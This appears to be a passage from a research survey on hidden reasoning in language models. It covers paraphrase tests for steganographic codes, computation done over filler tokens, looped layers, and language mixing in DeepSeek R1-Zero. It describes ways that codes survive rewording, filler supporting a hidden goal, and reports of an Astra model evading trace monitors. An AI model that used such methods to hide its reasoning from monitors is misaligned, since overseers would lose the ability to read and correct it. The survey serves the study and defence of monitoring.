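A paraphraser also can't undo a choice if it can't come up with an alternative. If the model illustrates an idea with one example out of many, a weaker paraphraser may reword the example without replacing it. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found more generally that hidden content can survive rewording when it is encoded in ideas rather than words.

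### What a drop in accuracy means

Liu and colleagues checked whether the rewording test can detect a code in a reasoning model when there definitely is one. They fine-tuned a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on 5,000 traces for each of three tasks. In these traces, a fixed codebook had replaced the numbers and key terms with other words. GPT-4o-mini then reworded what the model wrote. If p is the probability of the model's original answer before rewording and q is the probability afterwards, their score is:

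(log q − log p) / −(log q + log p)

A score of 0 means that rewording made no difference, and a score near −1 means that it ruined the answer. During training, the coded models' scores dropped relative to a healthy model's. But the difference was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, most visibly on a task about finding the largest island in a grid. A developer who tested only the finished model might therefore miss a code that was obvious halfway through training.

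The score is also hard to interpret on its own because it exaggerates small changes near certainty. A fall from 99% to 90% scores −0.83, while a fall from 90% to 50% scores only −0.74. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each model with its own earlier state.

Even a large drop doesn't establish that there is a code. The clearest evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), which tested nine open reasoning models on 600 maths problems that all of them could solve. The researchers interrupted the traces at five points and altered them in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, pasting in a paragraph from Wikipedia, or having another model reword everything written so far. The original model then continued from the altered trace eight times.

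The models nearly always recovered. When a passage about slavery and the American Civil War appeared in the middle of an algebra problem, one model wrote that it was off topic and continued solving the problem. Rewording caused the most consistent drop on the maths problems, although it was meant to be one of the harmless changes.

This seems to have happened because the paraphraser removed the hesitation. It turned openings like "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and "let me break this down" into confident textbook prose. In the models' ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. In the reworded passages this fell to about 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Three models wrote traces about 60% shorter, although two others wrote much longer ones. Von Recum and colleagues think the models stopped checking their own reasoning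 as they usually do.

To test this on a set of logic problems, they added the word "Wait" after each altered passage. For traces reworded early, the share of problems that models mostly got right rose by 3 percentage points. That supports the explanation, but the effect is modest. The comparison with the other six changes is also uneven, because rewording altered the whole trace so far and the others altered only one step.

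"Wait" has its ordinary meaning, and a monitor can read it as easily as the model can. The paraphraser dropped such words because it treated them as style, and the researchers' check of 100 reworded traces for changes in meaning did not prevent the problem. An investigator would have to rule out losses like this one before attributing a drop in accuracy to a secret code.

### Training on reworded traces

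A model may also do worse simply because a reworded trace looks unfamiliar. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes an exploratory test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to break its reasoning into blocks. Its accuracy on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, fell by 7% even though nobody reworded the trace. If formatting alone is this disruptive, it is hard to learn anything by rewording a trace while the model is writing it.

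The disruption is also a problem for the defence. A developer could get the model used to the paraphraser by training the two together, but the paraphraser would then no longer be applied after the model's codes were fixed. Training could favour whatever codes survived that particular paraphraser, and the ceiling of 3 bits per kilobyte would not apply.

Fabien Roger, by then at Anthropic, found a way to run the test without giving the model unfamiliar text. He collected 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached correct answers to maths problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword the traces. He then fine-tuned two copies of the base model, the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from before its reasoning training, one on the original traces and the other on the reworded ones. Each copy then solved MATH problems in the style it had learned.

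The copy that learned from reworded traces and the copy that learned from the originals differed by about 1.4 percentage points, while having a trace at all added more than 50. The first should have done clearly worse if the original traces had worked because of a code in their wording. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models and again found little difference.

How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly the rewording would have broken a code. Roger thinks it very likely that rewording by Claude 3.5 Sonnet disrupted at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning. Encoded reasoning would then contribute at most about five times the observed gap, or 7 points. On the same assumption, a gap of 5 points in a future model would be alarming, because encoded reasoning could account for 25 points, half of what the trace contributes. This bound is rough because the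 first few visible steps might provide most of a trace's benefit, so a small loss of accuracy could correspond to a larger amount of hidden reasoning.

The test could fail mainly if the paraphraser changes the style in a consistent way. For example, a model might use a numbered list to record one intermediate result and a bulleted list to record another. If the paraphraser always swaps the two kinds of list, the code survives in reverse, and the new copy can learn it. If the paraphraser always uses bullets, or chooses at random, the code is lost. Roger told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to follow standard formatting rules and sampled its output with some randomness, so both of these probably happened to some degree. When he had it reword the traces in separate chunks, making the style less consistent, accuracy was somewhat lower, especially for small models. That could mean more of a code was lost, or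 just that inconsistent text is harder to learn from.

Deleting words at random is a cruder way to break a code. Removing 5% of words from the training traces reduced accuracy slightly, and removing 20% reduced it much more. If the original traces contained a fragile code, deletion should have reduced accuracy more for them than for the reworded ones, but there was no significant difference. Anthropic calls this evidence ambiguous because base models are poor at imitating badly damaged text.

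The published examples also show that the rewording was not very faithful. In one, the model correctly works out that csc 330° is −2, then writes that it will double-check. The paraphraser turns this into "This is wrong." The copy trained on reworded traces picked up the phrase and used it after both correct and mistaken steps. This paraphraser exaggerated the model's doubts, whereas the one in von Recum and colleagues' experiment removed them. Accuracy held up anyway, which makes a dependence on exact wording less likely.

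Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a similar evaluation of that later model, in which replacing its traces with paraphrases did not reduce its ability to solve maths problems. Anthropic concludes that, at least on maths, Opus 4.6 does not use its trace in ways that humans cannot read. Anthropic expects the result to hold more widely, because maths is one of the heavily trained areas where hidden reasoning should be most useful. If that is right, the model can reason about a topic its trace does not mention only inside its forward passes, which leaves little room for elaborate planning.

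The step from maths to other topics is the weak part of this argument. Roger and Greenblatt's account requires both a penalty for writing the steps openly and a benefit from hiding them, and developers have little reason to penalise a model for writing out its algebra. Anthropic says it does not directly train its models to make their reasoning look any particular way, but it acknowledges an indirect route. Opus 4.6 learned early on from transcripts of older models, and some of those models' ancestors had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A test for codes would be more informative on tasks where such incentives had applied.

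Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a model needed a code on 1% of problems, losing the code would lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, less than the gap Roger found and judged small.

### Text that the paraphraser cannot read

All of these experiments assume that the paraphraser understands what it is rewording. Roger and Greenblatt saw that it might not. In a computer program, for instance, the order of two commands could carry a hidden bit, but a weak paraphraser may not know whether it can safely swap them. They were still thinking of text that looks normal. Illegible traces are a harder case, because the paraphraser can see that something is odd but has no reliable meaning to restate. It has to delete the odd words, guess at them or copy them. The illegible version of the shop sum could come out in any of these ways:

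| What the paraphraser does | Reworded trace |
| --- | --- |
| Deletes | 17, 24, 408. 13, 31, 403. 811. |
| Guesses | Seventeen boxes at 24 come to 408 and thirteen at 31 come to 403. Adding the two results gives 811. |
| Copies | Seventeen 24s perch 408 and thirteen 31s perch 403, then fold perch perch, marrow 811. |

When a paraphrase deletes a passage, it tests whether the model needs the passage at all. If accuracy holds, the model could solve these problems without those words. If accuracy falls, the words helped, but they might have had a private meaning, carried a hidden code or merely given the model extra forward passes. An investigator who wants to know whether a passage matters would do better to remove it deliberately, as later researchers did by cutting illegible traces short.

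If the paraphraser guesses at the meaning, the result is harder to interpret, because the paraphraser may do some of the reasoning itself. If "fold perch perch" was meaningless and the paraphraser replaces it with a correct instruction to add, accuracy could hold or even rise, and the trace would appear to have contained a step that was never there. If the guess is wrong, the mistake itself could lower accuracy. Lanham and colleagues guarded against helpful additions by hiding the question from the paraphraser, but without the question it would be even less likely to work out what "perch" means. An investigator could instead ask several paraphrasers to restate the passage separately, and avoid drawing conclusions from any one version if they disagree.

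Guessing is also the most dangerous outcome for monitoring. A monitor that sees only the reworded trace receives fluent, sensible prose, with no sign that the original was unreadable or that the paraphraser made up the connecting steps.

When the paraphraser copies odd wording instead of replacing it, accuracy stays the same because nothing that matters has changed. The null result is falsely reassuring, since any private vocabulary or hidden code passes through intact, as NNOLMH did. Investigators can easily detect copying if they measure how much of the odd wording survives in the reworded traces, as well as accuracy.

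Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to reword. That may be reasonable for a model's answers. But a developer who applied this penalty to traces in training would be rewarding the model for reasoning that looks normal, and Roger and Greenblatt expect that kind of pressure to produce encoded reasoning.

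## Filler tokens: computation that the text does not show

A row of dots carries no information, so replacing it with a row of commas loses nothing. If the dots help a model, they do so by giving the network more positions at which to compute.

Positions share results through an operation called attention, which only passes information from lower layers to higher ones. At its tenth layer, for example, a position can use what earlier positions had computed by their ninth. If a model with 60 layers has 50 dots between the question and the answer, it has 50 more positions at which to compute, and the answer position can use results from all of them. But each time one position builds on another's result, the calculation moves up at least one layer, so a chain of dependent results can't be longer than the number of layers. A written word gets around this limit by carrying a result back to the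 first layer, but a dot can't carry a result because it is the same whatever the model has just computed.

### Null results in 2023

The first tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler tokens. In the same study that reworded traces, Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, and the model did no better than when it answered immediately. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) had models write unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem, which did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

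It was unclear why filler had failed. Transformers might be unable to use it, or these models might never have learned how. The test questions might also have contained too little work that could run in parallel.

### A task built for dots

Pfau and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training small networks on problems suited to filler tokens. In the main problem, 3SUM, the network gets a list of inputs, each a short row of digits, and must decide whether any three inputs add up to zero. The addition treats each digit position separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 2 + 1 counts as 0.

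For the inputs A = (0,5), B = (7,5), C = (2,2) and D = (1,3), the answer is yes, because B + C + D = (10,10), which is zero modulo 10. One way to find this is to add up every pair and look for a third input that brings the total to zero.

| Pair | Sum (last digits) | Input needed to reach (0,0) | In the list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A + B | (7,0) | (3,0) | No |
| A + C | (2,7) | (8,3) | No |
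| A + D | (1,8) | (9,2) | No |
| B + C | (9,7) | (1,3) | Yes, D |
| B + D | (8,8) | (2,2) | Yes, C |
| C + D | (3,5) | (7,5) | Yes, B |

No row depends on any other, so the model can process each one at its own dot. At one layer, it adds up the pair for each dot. At the next, it looks for the missing input for each pair. At the answer position, it then checks whether any of these searches succeeded. Twelve inputs make 66 pairs instead of 6, so the model needs more dots but no more stages.

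Without dots, the network has far fewer positions in which to do the same work. One layer of attention compares inputs two at a time, but a list of twelve contains 220 groups of three. Pfau and colleagues therefore expected a small network to run out of capacity as the lists grew, though they had no proof.

The network had four layers and 34 million parameters and learned from scratch on 10 million problems. Half of the training examples included the pair sums, and the other half had dots in their place. With dots, the network solved 100% of the test problems with lists of twelve. Networks that answered immediately could learn lists of six, but they got only 66% right on lists of twelve, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

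To check that a trained network was computing with the dots, the researchers froze it and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That fits the pair-by-pair method, since the network had about two dots for each pair.

In a second task, the network had to count the pairs that add up to zero. Every digit had been shifted by a random amount, which was given only in the last token of the question, so the network couldn't start the calculation while reading. The filler was the question repeated with dots in between. The best networks reached 94% accuracy with filler, compared with 79% without it and 95% with a written trace.

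These results showed that transformers can use filler, but that learning to do so is hard. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. The network needed training examples with the pair sums written out, because a row of dots doesn't show the intermediate steps.

The written examples also had to be unusual. A person solving the problem above would probably look at the first digits, see that only those of B, C and D sum to zero, and check the second digits for that group alone. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. Pfau and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of dots and ordinary traces like this, and in eight of nine runs the dots gave no benefit. The ninth network did well but hardly needed the dots.

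Most written human reasoning is step-by-step in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler tokens. But they warned that if ordinary text turned out to contain enough examples of parallel working to learn from, and enough problems suited to it, models would probably start doing computation unrelated to the tokens they produced.

### Why dots cannot replace steps

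Circuit theory gives an exact form of the limit on filler. A circuit is a network of simple gates that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates can include majority gates, which output a one if more than half of their inputs are ones. Multiplying two numbers is in TC0, because a circuit can compute all the partial products in parallel and then add them in a fixed number of layers.

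William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0, and Pfau and colleagues point out that the proof also covers transformers given filler tokens. Suppose that for an input of length n, a circuit with n² gates can do everything the transformer does. Adding n² dots makes the input about n² tokens long, so the circuit now needs about (n²)² = n⁴ gates. The circuit is much wider, but n⁴ is still a power of n and the number of layers has not changed, so the transformer with dots can still solve only problems in TC0.

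Tracking the order of items through a long series of shuffles is probably outside TC0, though this is a conjecture. If so, a transformer cannot solve the task for every series length by writing dots, but it can by writing out the intermediate steps. This argument assumes that the filler is the same whatever the model has computed. If the model could choose between dots and commas, it could store a result in that choice, and the text would then be a code.

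Filler tokens can still help a transformer with problems inside TC0. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three inputs sum to zero, so it involves three nested choices, one for each input. For a problem with k nested choices over n inputs, n^k filler tokens are enough to give every combination its own position. That number quickly becomes impractical, but 3SUM needs only n² filler tokens because attention handles the last choice.

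TC0 describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it does not measure how much a particular model can compute before it runs out of layers. Today's large models have far more layers than the four in Pfau and colleagues' network.

### Large models that gain without special training

By the end of 2025, the null results no longer held for the strongest models. Ryan Greenblatt, who had co-written the 2023 warning about encoded reasoning, found that recent models from Google and Anthropic performed better with filler, though nobody had trained them to use it. In one set of tests for Redwood Research, he asked questions that link two or three facts, where each fact supplies the subject of the next. The models had to answer without a reasoning trace, after filler made up of the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the three-fact questions from 18% to 34%.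 Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

Greenblatt found similar gains on maths problems. In another post for Redwood Research, he estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, without writing a trace, could solve half of the competition problems that take a typical contestant 3.5 minutes. He also estimated that this time had been doubling every nine months. The times are rough because he had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long people would need.

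The gains vary widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives accuracy without and with filler for six of the models.

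| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 30 points on nested arithmetic, but this result is hard to interpret. The researchers could not insert filler into that model's replies themselves, so the attempts they scored may not be representative. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the nested arithmetic right without filler, so filler could raise its score by at most 0.2 points.

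The gains on arithmetic are surprising because Pfau and colleagues had expected that adding whole numbers would be too simple for filler to help a large model.

A gain from filler does not prove that the model computed anything at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any of the preceding text, including the question. On multiplication problems without solved examples in the prompt, the gain remained. The model could not have used those positions to work on the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing where the model directed its attention. Filler can also disrupt a model's behaviour. Using lists of animals or fruits as filler cut one Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication from about 91% to almost nothing, largely because the model stopped giving short answers.

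*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions when smaller open models got extra spaces, dots or line breaks. The same caution applies to these results. The smallest models tended to gain most, but if hidden reasoning explained the gains, the more capable models would probably benefit more, as they did in Greenblatt's results.

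### Reading the values behind the dots

Better evidence comes from studying the network's internals. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on problems with known intermediate values. In one type, the model had to add two factual numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). Another type consisted of short systems of equations with invented variable names.

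Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains on the two-fact sums were smaller, at 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3 and 8 for Kimi K2. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

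The researchers then looked for the intermediate results with the logit lens, which converts the network's internal values partway through its layers into tokens as if they were the final output. On the two-fact sums, the first number usually appeared at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers typically still appeared but the total did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

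To test whether the stored values affected the answer, Brauer and colleagues paired problems that added the same number to different facts, and copied the values stored at the dots from one problem into the other. The answer to the problem they copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases. This shows that the model was using what it had computed at the dots, at least on these problems.

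Filler seems to have made the model more reliable at a chain of equations that already fitted within its depth. Each value depends on the one before, which makes the equations look like a poor fit for filler, but the chain had only four steps and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over many positions. Filler would not help with a chain too long for the layers, so this result is compatible with the limit set by TC0.

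A monitor with access to the network's internals could recover some of this reasoning. The researchers built an automatic procedure that collects the 50 tokens that stand out most across the dots and has a second language model infer what the first was thinking about. Without seeing the question or the answer, the second model found the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the problems that the first had solved. It relied partly on context from other tokens, such as the names of elements. When the researchers kept only the numbers, the rate for DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums fell from 82% to 36%. An intention to deceive would be harder to find than a number, because no single token stands for it.

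In principle, a model could use filler tokens to do something its reader would object to. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without reducing its accuracy on even ones. Filler did not significantly improve performance in two harder conditions. This is a modest ability, since the last digits of the two numbers are enough to tell whether their product is odd. The researchers also gave the model the hidden goal, so the experiment did not test whether a model would pursue one of its own.

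### More work in each forward pass

A model that can do enough in a single forward pass does not need filler either. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported on what made OpenAI's models better at working without a trace (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). They also studied controllability, since a model would need to control its trace to replace its reasoning with padding on purpose.

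They found that models reason better without a trace when the base model they start from has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers train base models to predict text, so lowering perplexity is close to the purpose of that training. A developer could hardly avoid this effect without giving up much of the general improvement in its models. The pseudonymous author draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and urges every leading developer to publish the figures, as OpenAI has.

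Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both make traces more controllable, according to Pachocki and colleagues, although results from OpenAI's March 2026 benchmark had suggested the opposite. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compliance with the instructions has since risen from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

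Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in separate tests the more controllable models were no better at getting past monitoring. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces.

### Looped layers in Astra

Some changes in architecture also improve a model's reasoning when it doesn't write a trace. Public concern about Astra has centred on one of these, its reported use of looped layers. If a block of 20 layers runs three times, each token goes through 60 layers' worth of computation. This added depth allows longer chains of dependent steps, which dots cannot provide because they only make the network wider.

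How much computation a recurrent model can do without showing it in text depends on the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four, based on a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist, and argues that the design would be much less worrying if developers could not easily add more. Theory supports that distinction, because a transformer with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed depth and so stays in TC0. A transformer that ran more loops on longer problems could leave TC0 and do internally what models now have to write down.

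OpenAI's safety overview for Astra does not mention looped layers. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI said it was confident that changes in architecture had not caused the fall in monitorability, which accompanied Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, similarly argues that looping does not suppress a reasoning trace. He says it may reduce how much a model needs to write, but a larger model without loops would have the same effect.

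OpenAI's statement is not easy to reconcile with its November study. If architecture can improve a model's ability to reason without a trace, and Astra's ability to do so rose as its monitorability fell, then looping could have contributed indirectly to that fall. The statement and the study could both be right if the loops added little to this ability. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without loops.

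Whatever the cause, Astra more often produces empty or nearly empty traces. Financial Express reports that in some of OpenAI's simulated attacks, it succeeded at the highest reasoning setting with no trace at all, using only calls to its software tools. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading trace monitors in some tests, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

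### Whether models use filler unprompted

The 2024 warning has proved right about what models can do. Several large models can use meaningless tokens for computation without special training, which Pfau and colleagues had thought unlikely for the models of their time. But researchers supplied the filler in nearly all of these experiments, and none of the studies found a model adopting it without examples, instructions or a training setup that encouraged it.

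Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, comes closest to using filler on its own. Brauer and colleagues showed it examples and told it not to reason in words, and it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%, and counting to 25 raised it to 46%. A model can therefore both produce filler and benefit from it, but Kimi K2.5 had been told what to do.

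Reinforcement learning has not taught models to make good use of that ability. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication and let it choose its filler after seeing assorted examples. Within about 30 training steps, it had settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. Yet it was only about 1 percentage point more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right than without filler. Supervised fine-tuning did not teach the model to benefit from filler either.

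In another of their experiments, the model wrote one block of reasoning for each of two questions, and training penalised it if the first block contained anything relevant to the second question. The model came to fill the first block with empty talk. Deleting that block lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the full score. So although the drop is what one would expect if the empty talk were working as filler, the model needed only a sign that some text had come before.

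One reason to expect empty traces rather than long rows of dots is that every token a model writes takes time and money, and a model that can already solve a problem in one pass gains nothing from padding. Filler that the developer inserts is faster to process, because a network can read existing tokens all at once but has to write new ones one by one. Baherwani and colleagues therefore expect developers to look for ways to move computation into inserted text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a related approach, in which training teaches a model to reason in special tokens that are not words. Unlike filler, these tokens can also store information, because the model chooses among them.

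Readers can easily notice filler dots, but they would have no reason to suspect ordinary sentences that provided the same extra token positions for computation. Pfau and colleagues considered this the worse case because the text would describe reasoning unrelated to what the network was computing. Illegible words, too, might help the model only by adding positions.

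## Language mixing in R1-Zero and later models

Researchers supplied the filler tokens and most of the codes described so far, but language mixing, or switching between human languages within one trace, appeared without anyone asking for it. DeepSeek reported language mixing in R1-Zero, an experimental model that it rewarded only for correct answers and a simple format.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

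Developers usually fine-tuned a model on worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and did not tell it how to reason or which language to reason in.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program scored them, and the training method compared each score with the rest of the group:

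advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If three of the four correct attempts happen to contain Chinese words, those words become more likely, whether or not they helped produce the right answer.

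During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, with more checking and second attempts, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. All the training questions were in English or Chinese. Guo and colleagues think the mixing may come from the text the base model had learned from, which was also mostly in those two languages.

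### The repair in R1

DeepSeek tidied R1's traces mainly so that users would find them easier to follow. The repair had four stages:

1. Guo and colleagues collected R1-Zero's attempts at thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and readable text, using a filter for mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational first person, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The instructions to the model included translating the reasoning into the language of the question.
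2. They fine-tuned the base model on these traces, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. The resulting model produced about 600,000 correct traces for another round of fine-tuning. The researchers again removed traces with mixed languages, along with those containing long paragraphs or blocks of code.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning kept the language reward and added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

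R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues warn that this style may win more trust from users than it deserves, because DeepSeek engineered it. They also say that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", meaning the model might have found useful ways of reasoning that people would not think to demonstrate.

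The scores at each stage, in per cent, give that remark some support:

| Stage | AIME 2024 (maths) | CNMO 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| After fine-tuning on rewritten traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
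| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

R1's score on the CNMO, a Chinese school mathematics olympiad, stayed below R1-Zero's, although R1 did much better at coding. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the small number of rewritten traces. The repair changed the model's style, training data and choice of language at the same time, so the table cannot show how much performance was lost by making the text readable.

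### The language-consistency reward

The added reward is a simple fraction:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If a model answers an English question with a 500-word trace that includes 20 Chinese words, its language reward is 480/500, or 0.96. DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. Ignoring formatting, a correct answer after that trace earns 1.96 points, while a wrong answer after a trace entirely in English earns 1. The Chinese words lower the reward by only 0.04, but this can still matter because training compares each attempt only with others at the same question. When all 16 attempts are correct, their rewards differ only in the language score, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies that difference.

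The language consistency reward puts a fairly benign kind of pressure on the trace, because it gives a model no incentive to hide a step that it could write in English. It also doesn't prevent private vocabulary, since "perch" counts as an English word whatever the model uses it to mean. The harmlessness reward in the final stage is more worrying because the model that assigned it evaluated the trace as well as the answer. Roger and Greenblatt's argument is about that kind of penalty.

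To measure how much the language reward hurt performance, Guo and colleagues trained a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Without the reward, the model's traces mixed languages more and more as training went on, whereas the reward kept their language consistent. Maths scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

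Later researchers have cited this result as evidence that language mixing helps models reason. The evidence is weak because the loss was slight, appeared on only one of two benchmarks, and came from a model with about a hundredth of R1's parameters.

### When mixing enters

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to find which stage of training introduces language mixing. They gave models from two Chinese developers the 500 competition maths problems in MATH500, in both Chinese and English, and counted every change of language in the output, ignoring formulas. The table shows the results for the Chinese versions.

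| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
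| R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | Several stages, with the language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on only 0.6% of the English problems, and R1-Zero and R1 never did. Across the problems tested, the models mostly switched from Chinese to English.

Li and colleagues conclude that outcome-based reinforcement learning triggers language mixing, though they call the claim preliminary because the finished models also differ in other ways. They also followed one small model through reinforcement learning. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At the checkpoints up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, so training would have reinforced them. Single-language responses scored higher at step 1,200 but had disappeared by the next checkpoint.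 The early advantage of mixing may have been enough to make it persist after it stopped helping.

The figures for R1-Zero and R1 seem to contradict DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero mixed languages, which was why DeepSeek introduced the language reward. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from how they generated text. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, while DeepSeek used sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a Chinese word has a 5% chance of appearing at a given point in an English sentence, sampling will produce it about one time in 20, but greedy decoding will never produce it if another word is more likely.

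The last column of the table resolves part of the contradiction. R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, but about twice as much of its text was in the wrong language. DeepSeek's reward is based on how many words are foreign, not how often the language changes, so R1 had improved on roughly what it was trained to improve.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a more controlled experiment, comparing the same small models before and after reinforcement learning. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on school arithmetic in Ukrainian, its accuracy rose from about 54% to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its traces fell from about 83% to 0.3%. Nearly all the other words were English. Replacing one language with another goes further than mixing them, but the cause is probably similar: the model sometimes used English, those attempts succeeded more often,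 and training reinforced them.

The researchers tested that account by restricting the model to its likelier words during training, so that it would rarely try English. Its traces then stayed about 81% Ukrainian, and its accuracy reached only 64% to 66%. A language-consistency reward also kept the traces in Ukrainian, again with a smaller gain in accuracy. The difficulty of the training problems also affected the language used. A model trained on easy problems in Korean kept to Korean, but adding harder problems to the training set reduced Korean from 94% to 14.5% of its words on the same arithmetic test.

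### Whether mixing improves the answers

Li and colleagues tested the effect of language mixing by removing all the English options each time QwQ-32B-Preview chose its next token, so it could reason only in Chinese or mathematical notation. On the Chinese version of MATH500, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 91%.

They then tried 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. This time the model did better when it could use only Chinese. It had presumably learned from many Gaokao questions and solutions in Chinese, so switching to English meant working in its weaker language. An obvious objection to the first test is that forbidding a token the model was about to write could itself hurt performance, but on the Gaokao questions any such harm was smaller than the benefit of using only Chinese.

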